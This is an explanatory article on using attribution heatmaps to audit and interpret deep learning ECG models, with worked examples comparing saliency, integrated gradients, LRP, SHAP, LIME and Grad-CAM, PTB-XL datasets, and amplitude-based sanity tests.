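# Explaining deep learning models for ECG analysis: using attribution methods for auditing and discovery

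## What an ECG model reads and what an explanation should show

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The test is cheap and painless, and doctors use it to find rhythm disturbances, damage from heart attacks and overgrown heart muscle. Over the past decade, researchers have trained deep neural networks to make these diagnoses directly from the signal and to predict facts about a patient that no doctor can see in it. The networks output probabilities without reasons, so researchers use attribution methods to try to provide part of the explanation. These methods score every point of the recording for its importance to a prediction, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the trace. They use the heatmaps mainly to audit models before hospitals rely on them and to search for disease patterns that cardiology has not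 yet described.

### One heartbeat in twelve leads

A heartbeat starts with an electrical impulse in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The impulse spreads across both atria, slows at the atrioventricular node and passes through it to the two ventricles, the lower chambers, which pump blood out of the heart. Muscle cells depolarize (discharge) as the impulse arrives, then repolarize (recharge). These events happen in a fixed order, and the ECG trace rises and falls with them. The table gives usual adult limits, mostly from three teaching texts: the University of Utah's *Characteristics of the Normal ECG*, the ECG chapter of the medical reference StatPearls (2026) and the University of Arkansas' *How to Interpret 12-Lead EKGs*.

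| Part of the beat | Event in the heart | Normal duration | Normal height |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-wave | The atria depolarize | Under 120 ms | Under 0.25 mV |
| PR interval (start of P-wave to start of QRS) | The impulse travels from atria to ventricles | 120–200 ms | – |
| QRS complex | The ventricles depolarize | 60–100 ms | Varies widely by lead and person |
| ST segment | The ventricles stay depolarized | 80–120 ms | Flat |
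| T-wave | The ventricles repolarize | Roughly 160 ms | Under 0.5 mV in the limb leads |

In the QRS complex, the Q-wave is a small first dip, the R-wave is the tall spike whose top is the R-peak, and the S-wave is the dip after it. The R-wave is usually much taller than the waves around it. *Pediatric Electrocardiogram in Preparticipation Screening* brings together studies of children in which the typical R-wave in one of the chest leads mostly measures 1.3 to 1.8 mV in boys from early school age, at least five times the adult upper limit for a P-wave. An explanation method that favours tall waves will therefore highlight the QRS complex in almost everybody, whatever the diagnosis.

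Normal ECGs also vary considerably between people. For instance, a flat, separate ST segment is usually absent, and according to the University of Utah text, the trace more often rises smoothly from the end of the QRS complex into the T-wave. Reporting how much importance falls on the ST segment therefore requires deciding where that segment ends.

The heart's electrical activity has a direction as well as a size, and a single trace cannot capture both. A standard ECG therefore has 12 leads, or views from different angles, and lasts 10 seconds. The six chest leads, V1 to V6, come from electrodes that run from the right edge of the breastbone round to the left side of the chest. The R-wave grows from V1 to V5, while the S-wave is deepest in V1 and V2. The six limb leads depend on only three electrodes, on the right arm (RA), the left arm (LA) and the left leg (LL). Lead I is the voltage LA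 − RA and lead II is LL − RA. The other four follow by arithmetic:

- III = II − I
- aVR = −(I + II)/2
- aVL = I − II/2
- aVF = II − I/2

Only two of the six limb leads are independent, so a full ECG has eight independent leads. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) gave their networks only eight leads (I, II and V1 to V6) in *Signal or noise?*, a comparison of 12 attribution methods. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* that the redundancy among the limb leads makes it hard to divide importance between them, because whatever one lead contains is partly present in the others.

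Six conditions come up again and again in this research. Their typical signs, largely as StatPearls describes them, are these:

- Left ventricular hypertrophy is an overgrown muscle wall in the left ventricle; the R-wave in V5 or V6 and the S-wave in V1 or V2 together exceed 3.5 mV.
- Bundle branch block is a failure of one of the two pathways that carry the impulse through the ventricles; the QRS complex lasts longer than 120 ms.
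- Atrioventricular block is slow or failed conduction from atria to ventricles; in its mildest form the PR interval exceeds 200 ms.
- Ischemia is a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle; the ST segment often sinks and the T-wave may change shape.
- Myocardial infarction, a heart attack, is the death of heart muscle from lack of blood; the ST segment often rises at first, and a wide or deep Q-wave can remain for years.
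- Atrial fibrillation is rapid, disorderly activity in the atria; the P-waves disappear and the beats come at irregular intervals.

Heatmaps suit some of these signs better than others. A deep Q-wave appears at one place on the trace, which an attribution method can highlight. A long PR interval is a distance between two places. It is unclear how a correct heatmap would show the missing P-wave of atrial fibrillation. Wagner and colleagues similarly found it difficult to judge from a heatmap whether the width of the QRS complex had mattered in bundle branch block.

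### The network and its outputs

To a computer, the recording is a grid of numbers, with one row per time point and one column per lead. A ten-second recording with 12 leads and 500 measurements per second in each lead contains 60,000 numbers. Wagner and colleagues used 2.5-second excerpts at 100 measurements per second, which contain 250 × 12 = 3,000 numbers.

The usual model is a one-dimensional convolutional neural network. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review by Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, found that this type was still predominant. Each filter in the first layer covers a short window of time across all leads, multiplies the values in the window by learned weights, adds up the products and moves to the next window. In the simpler of the two networks that Wagner and colleagues trained, the window is five time points long, about 50 ms, or roughly half a QRS complex.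 Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier layers and shorten the time axis, so each value there depends on a longer stretch of the recording. The network of Arends and colleagues has 22 convolutional layers and halves the time axis every two layers. An attribution method that takes its scores from a late layer can therefore locate importance only coarsely in time.

At the end, the network computes one number *z* for each diagnosis, and a sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

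p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each diagnosis has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not add up to one, and the same patient can score high for both hypertrophy and ischemia. Each attribution map concerns one chosen output, so the same ECG has different maps for hypertrophy and infarction.

A cardiologist can check diagnoses like these against the trace, but nobody can do this for other targets. Shaulian and colleagues trace the start of this line of work to a 2019 study by Attia and colleagues on the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that one beat pumps out. Doctors normally measure it by ultrasound. Attia's team used data from more than 44,000 patients to develop a convolutional network that recognises an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone. In a test on more than 52,000 other patients, it detected 86.3% of those with an ejection fraction this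 low and correctly ruled it out in 85.7% of the rest. Other networks estimate a patient's age or sex, and *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) includes both among its benchmark tasks.

In another study that the review covers, Raghunath and colleagues used a network to predict death within a year. The network kept most of its accuracy on ECGs that physicians had read as normal, and cardiologists who examined a selection of those ECGs could not reliably identify the patterns behind its predictions. Targets like this have no textbook sign to check a heatmap against, so an explanation would be most valuable for them, but a wrong one is also hardest to notice.

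### PTB-XL and PTB-XL+

Much of the research on explanations uses one public dataset, which Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues released in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (2020). It contains 10-second, 12-lead ECGs recorded from 1989 to 1996, taken from the archive of Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB). The current version has 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, slightly fewer than the first release. The labels come from 71 statements about diagnosis, wave shape and rhythm, and one ECG can have several. The diagnostic statements fall into five broad classes. *ECG-image-database*, a 2026 description of a dataset that reuses these recordings, gives the current counts: 9,514 normal ECGs, 5,469 with myocardial infarction, 5,235 with changes in the ST segment or T-wave, 4,898 with conduction disturbances such as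 bundle branch block, and 2,649 with hypertrophy.

Cardiologists wrote about 67% of the initial reports behind the labels, and the ECG device generated about 31%. Not all of the device-generated reports are known to have been checked by a human afterwards. Cardiologists and devices both use established criteria, so a network trained to reproduce their labels is likely to learn those criteria too. Agreement between a heatmap and the textbook is therefore partly to be expected.

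*PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) supplements PTB-XL with measurements from two commercial programs, by the University of Glasgow and GE Healthcare, and from the open-source ECGDeli. For nearly every ECG, it lists the heights and durations of the waves and when they begin and end. It also includes median beats, which condense a recording into one representative heartbeat with less noise. The two commercial programs agree well on most standard heights and intervals, with correlations above 0.9, while ECGDeli differs from them most on the small P-, Q- and S-waves. The measurements are useful for testing explanations because they give researchers targets with a known location. If a network is trained to predict the height of the P-wave in V1, the P-wave in that lead is very likely the part of the signal that should matter.

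### Three uses for an attribution map

An attribution map has the same shape as the input. For a recording with *T* time points and 12 leads, it consists of *T* × 12 scores, each indicating how much one measured value mattered to the chosen output. Different users need different things from the map. In their 2024 paper, Wagner and colleagues distinguish three uses.

A clinician may see the map alongside the model's output while deciding about a patient. Only a study with doctors can show whether they make better decisions with the map than without it. Even a perfectly accurate map would fail to improve their decisions if it confused them or made them trust a wrong prediction.

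Before a hospital deploys a model, an auditor checks whether it depends on something it should not, such as a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no valid connection with the condition. One patient's heatmap cannot show this dependence, so the auditor needs evidence from whole groups of patients. The heatmaps also have to reflect what the network actually computes, or the audit will test the heatmap method instead of the model. Models that are interpretable by design could avoid some of these problems, but as Wagner and colleagues note, an auditor cannot insist on them.

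In scientific discovery, researchers study the network to learn about the data. If the network predicts a condition well and an accurate attribution map traces the prediction to part of the heartbeat, that part may contain a sign nobody has described. The map shows only which pattern the network uses. To learn whether that pattern comes from the disease or from the hospital that supplied the recordings, researchers need to test it in other patients and preferably find a physiological reason for it. Agreement with textbooks helps little, because a new finding won't be in them.

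### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what experts expect to see. Auditing and discovery both need faithfulness. Plausibility is much easier to assess, because a cardiologist can judge it at a glance, which is probably why so many papers assess only plausibility. According to Arends and colleagues, the underlying assumption is that explanations which "look right" are also trustworthy.

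A heatmap can be plausible but unfaithful to the model. Arends and colleagues describe image research in which some attribution methods produced nearly the same heatmap after experimenters replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the objects in the picture, so if the heatmap still neatly outlines an object, the outline comes from the picture and the method.

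A faithful map can also look wrong. Suppose a network has to predict the height of the P-wave in lead III. It could subtract lead I from lead II, as in the lead arithmetic above, and not use lead III at all. A faithful map would then leave lead III blank, and a cardiologist would take it for a mistake. Wagner and colleagues mention a similar possibility involving timing. A network that predicts the height of a small wave might use the R-peak as a timing reference within the beat, and a faithful map would then assign some importance to the R-peak. A reader could not distinguish either map by eye from the output of a bad method.

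Even a map that is both faithful and plausible does not prove that the model is reliable. Shaulian and colleagues warn that a sensible-looking map does not show whether the model's probabilities are accurate or whether the model works on patients from elsewhere.

Heatmaps came to ECG research from computer vision, mostly as quick adaptations of methods for photographs. The most popular method has been GradCAM, which uses the activations of one of the network's inner layers, followed by saliency, which uses the size of the output's gradient with respect to each input value. Researchers usually showed a few maps and argued from them that the network used the same criteria as cardiologists. Wagner and colleagues objected that these researchers rarely justified their choice of method or its suitability for ECGs. The choice matters, because the four common methods they applied to the same trained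 network produced qualitatively different maps. The maps differ partly because each method gives "importance" a different mathematical meaning. If plausibility is the only criterion, a researcher can choose whichever map best matches what cardiologists look for.

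## Computing an attribution map

Every attribution method starts from a trained network, one recording and one chosen output, but the methods measure different things. Saliency and SmoothGrad measure how strongly the output would react to a small change at each point of the recording. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divide the output among the points, relative to a reference signal called the baseline input. Grad-CAM shows where activity in a late layer of the network raised the output. Arends and colleagues group their 12 methods similarly.

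A model with only two inputs is enough to show the differences. Suppose it computes a score for myocardial infarction from the height of the R-peak (R) and the level of the ST segment (ST) in one lead, both in millivolts:

z = 0.2 × R + 2 × ST

In one patient the R-peak measures 1.5 mV and the ST segment lies 0.1 mV above the flat line between beats. The R-peak adds 0.3 to the score and the ST segment adds 0.2, so z is 0.5. A real network receives thousands of voltages, but the formulas below apply to each one in the same way.

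### Sensitivity: saliency and SmoothGrad

Saliency uses the gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the output with respect to the input values. For the voltage x_i at one time point in one lead:

saliency_i = |∂z/∂x_i|

The derivative is the rate at which z changes when x_i changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can also compute the derivative for every voltage in one backward pass, with the weights held fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this method to photographs. They reasoned that even a complicated network behaves roughly like a linear model near any given input, and that the derivatives are that model's weights. At each pixel they kept only the largest of the three colour values. Doing the same across 12 leads would lose track of which lead each score came from,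 so ECG researchers usually keep one score per lead and time point.

In the two-input model the derivatives are 0.2 for R and 2 for ST. Saliency therefore gives ST 2/2.2, or 91%, of the importance.

Raw gradients produce speckled maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved from one picture to another that looked identical to a person, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input *n* times and average the *n* gradients:

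SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) × Σ_k ∂z/∂x_i, computed at x + noise_k

The user has to choose the amount of noise. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest input value, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. This rule works poorly for ECGs because the QRS complex sets the range. In a lead that runs from −0.5 to 1.5 mV, 10% is 0.2 mV, which is twice the ST elevation in the example and close to the upper limit for a normal P-wave. The averaged map would then describe how the network responds to traces whose small waves are partly hidden by noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) makes the related objection that, for images, some noisy copies fall outside the range of the data and add noise of their own to the map.

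### Contribution: gradient times input and integrated gradients

How much an output changes when a feature changes differs from how much that feature contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments. Each dollar in investment A becomes $1.05 and each dollar in investment B becomes $10, so the next dollar is better put into B. But if someone has put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, A accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

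Gradient times input measures contribution in this sense:

score_i = x_i × ∂z/∂x_i

For the patient above, R scores 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 and ST scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. ST now has 40% of the importance, down from 91%.

Multiplying by the voltage is one source of amplitude bias, the tendency to give tall waves high scores whatever the diagnosis. If the same patient had an R-peak of 3 mV, the ST segment's share would drop to 25%, even though the ST segment and the model were unchanged. A point on a 0.2 mV P-wave needs a gradient five times as large as a point at 1 mV on the R-wave to get the same score. A point at exactly 0 mV always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where the map can never highlight a black ball if black has the value 0. On an ECG, a flat ST segment at 0 mV may be the reason a network classifies the recording as normal, but gradient times input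 would leave it blank.

Saliency and gradient times input also fail when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x no importance, even though x caused the whole rise. A network could easily treat ST elevation this way, with a score that stops rising once the elevation is high enough.

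Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual recording x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

At α = 0 the input is the baseline, and at α = 1 it is the recording. For the function that levels off, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x the full score of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a number of steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral.

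Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to z(x) − z(x′), the difference between the output for the recording and the output for the baseline. The user can compare the sum with this difference and increase the number of steps if the two are not close.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a flat line (R = 0, ST = 0), the two-input model gives the same scores as gradient times input. If it is a normal beat with the same R-peak (R = 1.5, ST = 0), the R-peak scores zero because it does not differ from the baseline.

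| Method | Score of R | Score of ST | Share of ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.2 | 2 | 91% |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Integrated gradients, flat baseline | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Integrated gradients, normal beat as baseline | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

All the calculations in this table are correct, but each row uses a different comparison. Saliency compares the patient with the same patient after a tiny change. A flat baseline compares the patient with an ECG that has no heartbeat, and the R-peak accounts for 60% of that difference. The last row compares the patient with a healthy person whose R-peak is equally tall. Cardiologists usually have a comparison with healthy people in mind, so a map that highlights the R-peak looks biased to them even when it correctly explains the difference from a flat line.

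### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. A black image often meets both conditions. A flat ECG trace also contains no signal, but a network trained on patients has probably never received one, so its output may not be close to zero and the user needs to check it. The zero level also depends on preprocessing. If researchers subtract an average or leave slow drift in the trace, zero no longer coincides with the flat segment between beats, which changes the result of gradient times input.

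A normal beat fits the clinical question better as a baseline but is harder to construct. Its waves have to line up with the patient's, because a shift of a few hundredths of a second creates large differences on the steep slopes of the QRS complex. The map also depends on whose normal beat is the baseline. If the baseline in the example had an R-peak of 1.2 mV instead of 1.5 mV, R would score 0.06 and ST's share would fall from 100% to 77%. Averaging over many normal beats makes the map depend less on one person's anatomy but takes more computation.

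### Passing the output back: LRP and DeepLIFT

LRP starts with the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. Each neuron *j* has an amount of relevance r_j and divides it among the neurons *i* that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If neuron *i* has activation a_i and the connection has weight w_ij, the epsilon rule is:

r_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (s_j + ε × sign(s_j))] × r_j

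Here s_j is the neuron's total input, Σ_i a_i w_ij plus its bias (a learned constant). The small number ε prevents division by values close to zero. It also absorbs some relevance where the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory, as the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains.

In the two-input model, the total and the relevance to distribute are both 0.5. With a negligible ε, R receives (0.3/0.5) × 0.5 = 0.3 and ST receives 0.2, the same as with gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree if the network's only activation functions are ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero. LRP in effect replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the input is positive and both 0 when it is negative. *Not Just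 a Black Box* (2016) had derived the result earlier, including for networks with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) builds on it in a wider theory.

The equivalence holds only if s_j includes the biases and ε is negligible. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on ECGs and set ε to 0.5 × σ(x), which is not negligible. If ε were 0.5 in the two-input model, half the relevance would disappear, leaving scores of 0.15 and 0.1. Each input's share stays the same in such a small model, but shares can shift in a deep network because a large ε takes proportionally more from neurons with a small total input. Another common choice, the αβ rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately and can give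 a different map. Papers that report "LRP" without the rule and the value of ε therefore leave the method partly undefined.

Like LRP, DeepLIFT works backwards through the network, but it distributes the difference between the output for the recording and the output for a baseline. Ancona and colleagues found that it runs faster than integrated gradients and approximates it closely, except in networks that multiply activations together. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP and DeepLIFT because they can give different maps for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Integrated gradients always gives such networks the same map because it uses only the gradients of the function that the network computes.

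### SHAP variants and LIME

The SHAP methods build on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a shared payoff among players. Computing them involves replacing the baseline's values with the recording's one at a time, measuring how much each replacement changes the model's output, and averaging the change for each value over all possible orders.

Even with the same baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which would suit a diagnosis that requires two signs at once. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the output along the path. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because the output rises only when the second input replaces its baseline value, and either input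 can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Computing exact Shapley values for an ECG is impractical, because even a single ordering of the inputs takes about 3,000 runs of the network for an excerpt with 3,000 numbers. Shapley sampling estimates them from a limited number of random orderings, often treating whole segments of the signal, rather than single points, as inputs. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between the recording and randomly chosen baselines, while DeepLiftSHAP (also called DeepSHAP) averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines.

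LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the recording into segments, alters random selections of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from which segments were left unaltered. Each segment's weight in the simple model is its score. The scores depend on where the recording is divided and on what replaces the altered segments. Replacing a QRS complex with a flat line, for instance, produces an ECG unlike anything in the training data.

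ECG studies use all of these families. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) lists recent studies that use integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. One of these studies merges LIME and integrated gradients into a single map, which is difficult to interpret because a high score no longer corresponds to one defined quantity.

### The SIGN variant

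SIGN tries to remove amplitude bias by replacing the voltage in gradient times input with its sign, +1 or −1:

score_i = sign(x_i) × ∂z/∂x_i

In the example, R scores 0.2 and ST scores 2, so ST is back at 91%. The scores are the same size as for saliency, but their signs are more useful. Suppose a different model gives a higher score when the ST segment falls: z = 0.2 × R − 2 × ST. In a patient whose ST level is −0.1 mV, the ST segment adds 0.2 to the score and so supports the diagnosis. The plain gradient for ST is −2, because raising the voltage would lower the score, but the SIGN score is +2. Gumpfer and colleagues keep only positive scores when they compare maps with clinical guidelines, which would remove this ST segment from a plain gradient map but not from a SIGN map.

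SIGN can also modify LRP by making the substitution at the last step, where relevance reaches the input. In the comparison by Gumpfer and colleagues, the SIGN variants tracked wave height much less closely than the methods that multiply by the voltage.

With this correction, the scores no longer add up to anything meaningful. In the first example, they sum to 2.2, while z is 0.5. Where the trace is close to 0 mV, a little noise or drift can also flip the sign of a score without changing its size. The PR and ST segments, which SIGN is supposed to help with, lie close to 0 mV in most healthy people.

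### Late-layer activity: Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping and often written GradCAM, works with the activations of one layer inside the network, normally the last convolutional layer. Each channel *k* of that layer, which holds the output of one filter, has an activation A_k(t) at each of T′ time steps. Grad-CAM first gives the channel a weight, its average gradient over time:

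α_k = (1/T′) × Σ_t ∂z/∂A_k(t)

It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero:

map(t) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(t))

The last step stretches the map to the length of the recording. A high value at a given time means that channels that generally favour the diagnosis were active around then. Grad-CAM cannot be included in the table above because the two-input model has no inner layers.

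The map's time resolution is limited to that of the chosen layer. In the simpler network of Wagner and colleagues, each of the three convolutional layers moves its filter two time points at a time. These steps alone put neighbouring values in the last layer 80 ms apart, about the length of a QRS complex, and the pooling layers in between widen the gap.

Grad-CAM on a one-dimensional network also cannot separate the leads, because every filter in the first layer adds them up. The sum is 4 whether lead I contributes 3 and V1 contributes 1 or the other way round. Later layers receive only the sums, so the map has one value per time step and no lead axis. A figure that overlays this map on 12 traces shows the same colours on each one. Researchers who want Grad-CAM scores per lead need a network that keeps the leads apart up to the chosen layer, or information from another method.

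Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. The product has a score for each lead and time point, but all the detail about leads comes from guided backpropagation.

In *ExECG*, a software toolkit for explaining ECG models, Jang and Jo (2026) applied six attribution methods to one ECG and a network that detects atrial fibrillation. Saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the region of the P-wave, which disappears in this condition. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with different channel weights, highlighted other regions. Jang and Jo take the agreement among the first four methods as a sign that the network relies on the P-wave. They may be right, but the four methods are not independent, because SmoothGrad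 averages the gradients that saliency uses and Guided Grad-CAM includes Grad-CAM. The different result from integrated gradients is also only weak evidence against their conclusion. If the P-wave was small or absent and the baseline was flat, the method had to give the region low scores no matter how the network used it.

### Settings to report

Even after choosing a method, a user makes several decisions that can change the map. One is whether to explain the number z or the probability p that the sigmoid function makes of it. The two gradients are related by a simple formula:

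∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂x_i

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every point of a recording, so the choice between explaining p and explaining the logit does not affect the shares within a saliency map, but it does affect comparisons between patients. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so patients with the most certain diagnoses would contribute very little to a plain average of maps for p. With integrated gradients, the factor changes along the path, so the choice can also affect the shares within one map.

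Simonyan and colleagues had another reason to prefer the score before the final function when they generated typical images of a class. Their class probabilities summed to one, so the probability of one class could rise merely because the others fell. ECG networks with a separate sigmoid for each diagnosis do not have this problem. For LRP, z is still the safer starting point because a sigmoid turns z = 0 into p = 0.5, which would leave relevance to distribute even where the inputs had contributed nothing on balance. *Not Just a Black Box* also recommends the value before the sigmoid.

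Users also have to decide what to do with negative scores. Absolute values show where the network is sensitive but mix evidence for the diagnosis with evidence against it. Keeping only positive scores removes the evidence against the diagnosis. Signed scores contain the most information, but Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong in a large image network. The best choice depends on the purpose. Gumpfer and colleagues use positive scores to look for support in the regions named by guidelines, and absolute scores to measure how closely a map follows the height of the trace.

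Smoothing the finished map makes it easier to read but less precise. Arends and colleagues smoothed their maps over windows of 31 samples (62 ms at 500 samples per second) before comparing methods. An example in the toolkit of Jang and Jo combines scores in blocks of 25 samples, or 100 ms at their model's sampling rate. A whole normal QRS complex fits into such a block, so the map cannot show which part of it mattered. Limiting the colour scale also makes a map easier to read but less precise. Smilkov and colleagues cap the highest 1% of values because a few extreme points can otherwise turn the rest of the map black.

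Grad-CAM requires the user to choose a layer. An earlier layer gives finer time resolution, but its channels respond to simpler shapes, and their average gradients may be less informative about the diagnosis. Jang and Jo's software has explicit settings for the layer, the target output and, for methods that use randomness, the random seed.

Computing time mostly determines how many noisy copies, path steps or random orders to use. Arends and colleagues raised such settings until the maps stopped changing visibly, and they note that no objective rule exists for choosing them. Integrated gradients can at least be tested with the completeness check. Arends and colleagues limited their test set to 250 patients mainly because the maps take so much computation.

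### Transformer models

Many recent ECG models are transformers. A transformer represents the recording as a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that each represent a short stretch of signal. Its self-attention layers update each token with information from the others, weighted by relevance scores that the network computes.

Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, trained a convolutional network and a transformer on more than a million ECGs to recognise 77 conditions. They explained both models with LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME needed no adaptation because it only alters the input and observes the output. To apply Grad-CAM to the transformer, they arranged the tokens from the last attention layer in time order and treated them like the activations of a convolutional layer. In their examples, the transformer's maps were more concentrated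 than the convolutional network's, and Grad-CAM tended to highlight known signs such as a raised ST segment. They describe these findings as qualitative insight, not a full assessment.

Concentrated maps are easier to read, but they may highlight the wrong part of the recording. By the last layer, the token for one moment contains information from the whole recording, so Grad-CAM can show that this token mattered, but not that the signal at that moment did. The problem with leads also remains if the first stage of the model combines them, as the convolutional encoders in front of many ECG transformers do.

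Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients avoid both problems, at least in principle, because they follow the gradient through the attention layers back to the voltages and need no special version for transformers. The obstacle is the amount of computation. The transformer of Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues needs about 27 times as many operations per ECG as their convolutional network, and integrated gradients multiplies the number of operations by the number of steps.

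Some researchers use the attention weights as a map, since the model already computes them. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against this for an older type of network, because information can also reach the output by other routes. Transformers have such routes too, because each layer passes its input on directly as well as through attention.

LRP needs the most adaptation because self-attention multiplies activations by one another, and the epsilon rule above covers only weighted sums. Ancona and colleagues describe the same difficulty with LSTMs, an older type of network with multiplying gates, for which researchers had to adjust the propagation rule. Many transformers also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so LRP no longer reduces to gradient times input even in their ordinary layers. An LRP map of a transformer is therefore reproducible only if the paper reports which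 rule it used for attention and which for the other layers.

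## Testing a method on a task with a known answer

Researchers don't know in advance what the correct attribution map for a diagnosis looks like, so an odd map may reflect a bad method or unusual behavior in the network. Testing a network that measures a specific wave reduces this uncertainty, because the wave's location in the recording is known. Researchers can apply several attribution methods to the network and compare how much importance each one assigns to that location.

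### The amplitude test

Wagner and colleagues used tasks with known answers as a sanity check that a method should pass before anyone interprets its maps. They trained separate networks on PTB-XL to predict the height of the P-wave, the R-peak or the T-wave. They did this with both a small convolutional design and a larger residual one, for six experiments in total. Each network has 12 outputs, one per lead, and each output has its own map. They compared saliency, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM.

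The map for the height in V1 should highlight V1 and not the other leads, a property called spatial specificity. It should also highlight the wave in question and not the rest of the beat, which is temporal specificity. If a(t, m) is the size of the score at time *t* in lead *m*, on the map for the height of wave *w* in lead *l*, the two can be written as shares of the total importance:

spatial specificity = Σ_t a(t, l) / Σ_m Σ_t a(t, m)

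temporal specificity = Σ_m Σ_(t in w) a(t, m) / Σ_m Σ_t a(t, m)

A map that spreads importance evenly over the leads has a spatial specificity of 1/12, or about 0.08. Grad-CAM always gets this score on an ordinary one-dimensional network, because its map has no lead axis. For the temporal share, the reference value depends on the heart rate and the duration of the wave or complex. At 75 beats per minute, a beat lasts 800 ms, so an even spread would give 10% to a QRS complex of 80 ms and 20% to a T-wave of 160 ms. It is therefore fairer to compare the average importance per time point, or to look at where in the beat the importance peaks.

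Of the four methods, only saliency peaked at the right wave in all six experiments. It therefore cannot have favoured the QRS complex when the target was the P-wave or the T-wave, although the caption of the figure with these results can be read to mean that all the methods did.

A method that highlights the QRS complex in every recording would pass both R-peak experiments but fail the four P- and T-wave experiments, which makes those four more informative. The P-wave is also difficult for Grad-CAM because the method's time resolution is coarse and the top of the P-wave and the R-peak are typically only about 150 ms apart.

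The test also detects methods that ignore the network. A method that only outlines the waves in the recording, for example, would produce the same map for all 12 outputs. Because the shares of the 12 leads add up to one, its average spatial specificity would be 1/12. Its importance would also peak at the same wave whether the network measured P, R or T. A method that does better than this must be getting some information from the network, but measuring how much a map depends on the learned weights requires a separate test, in which researchers randomize them.

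### Why a small wave can lose to a tall one

Amplitude bias probably explains part of the difference between saliency and the methods that multiply by the voltage. Consider a simple model that measures a P-wave of 0.15 mV but also gives small, opposite weights to two neighbouring points near the top of the R-wave:

z = P + 0.1 × R₁ − 0.1 × R₂

If R₁ is 1.5 mV and R₂ is 1.4 mV, the model outputs 0.16 mV, which is almost correct. The two R-wave terms nearly cancel, so good training results would give no reason to remove them. Saliency gives the P-wave 1/1.2, or 83%, of the importance. Gradient times input scores the P-wave 0.15 and the two R-wave points 0.15 and −0.14. The P-wave then has only 34% of the total absolute score, and the map would fail the test. Integrated gradients with a flat baseline and LRP with a negligible ε give the same scores in this model.

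These scores are correct for a comparison with a flat line. But if the user added up the signed scores for each wave before taking absolute values, the R-wave's total would be 0.01 and the P-wave would have 94%. So the same method can pass or fail depending on whether the user takes absolute values before or after adding, and a report of the test should specify the order.

### When the network measures the wave somewhere else

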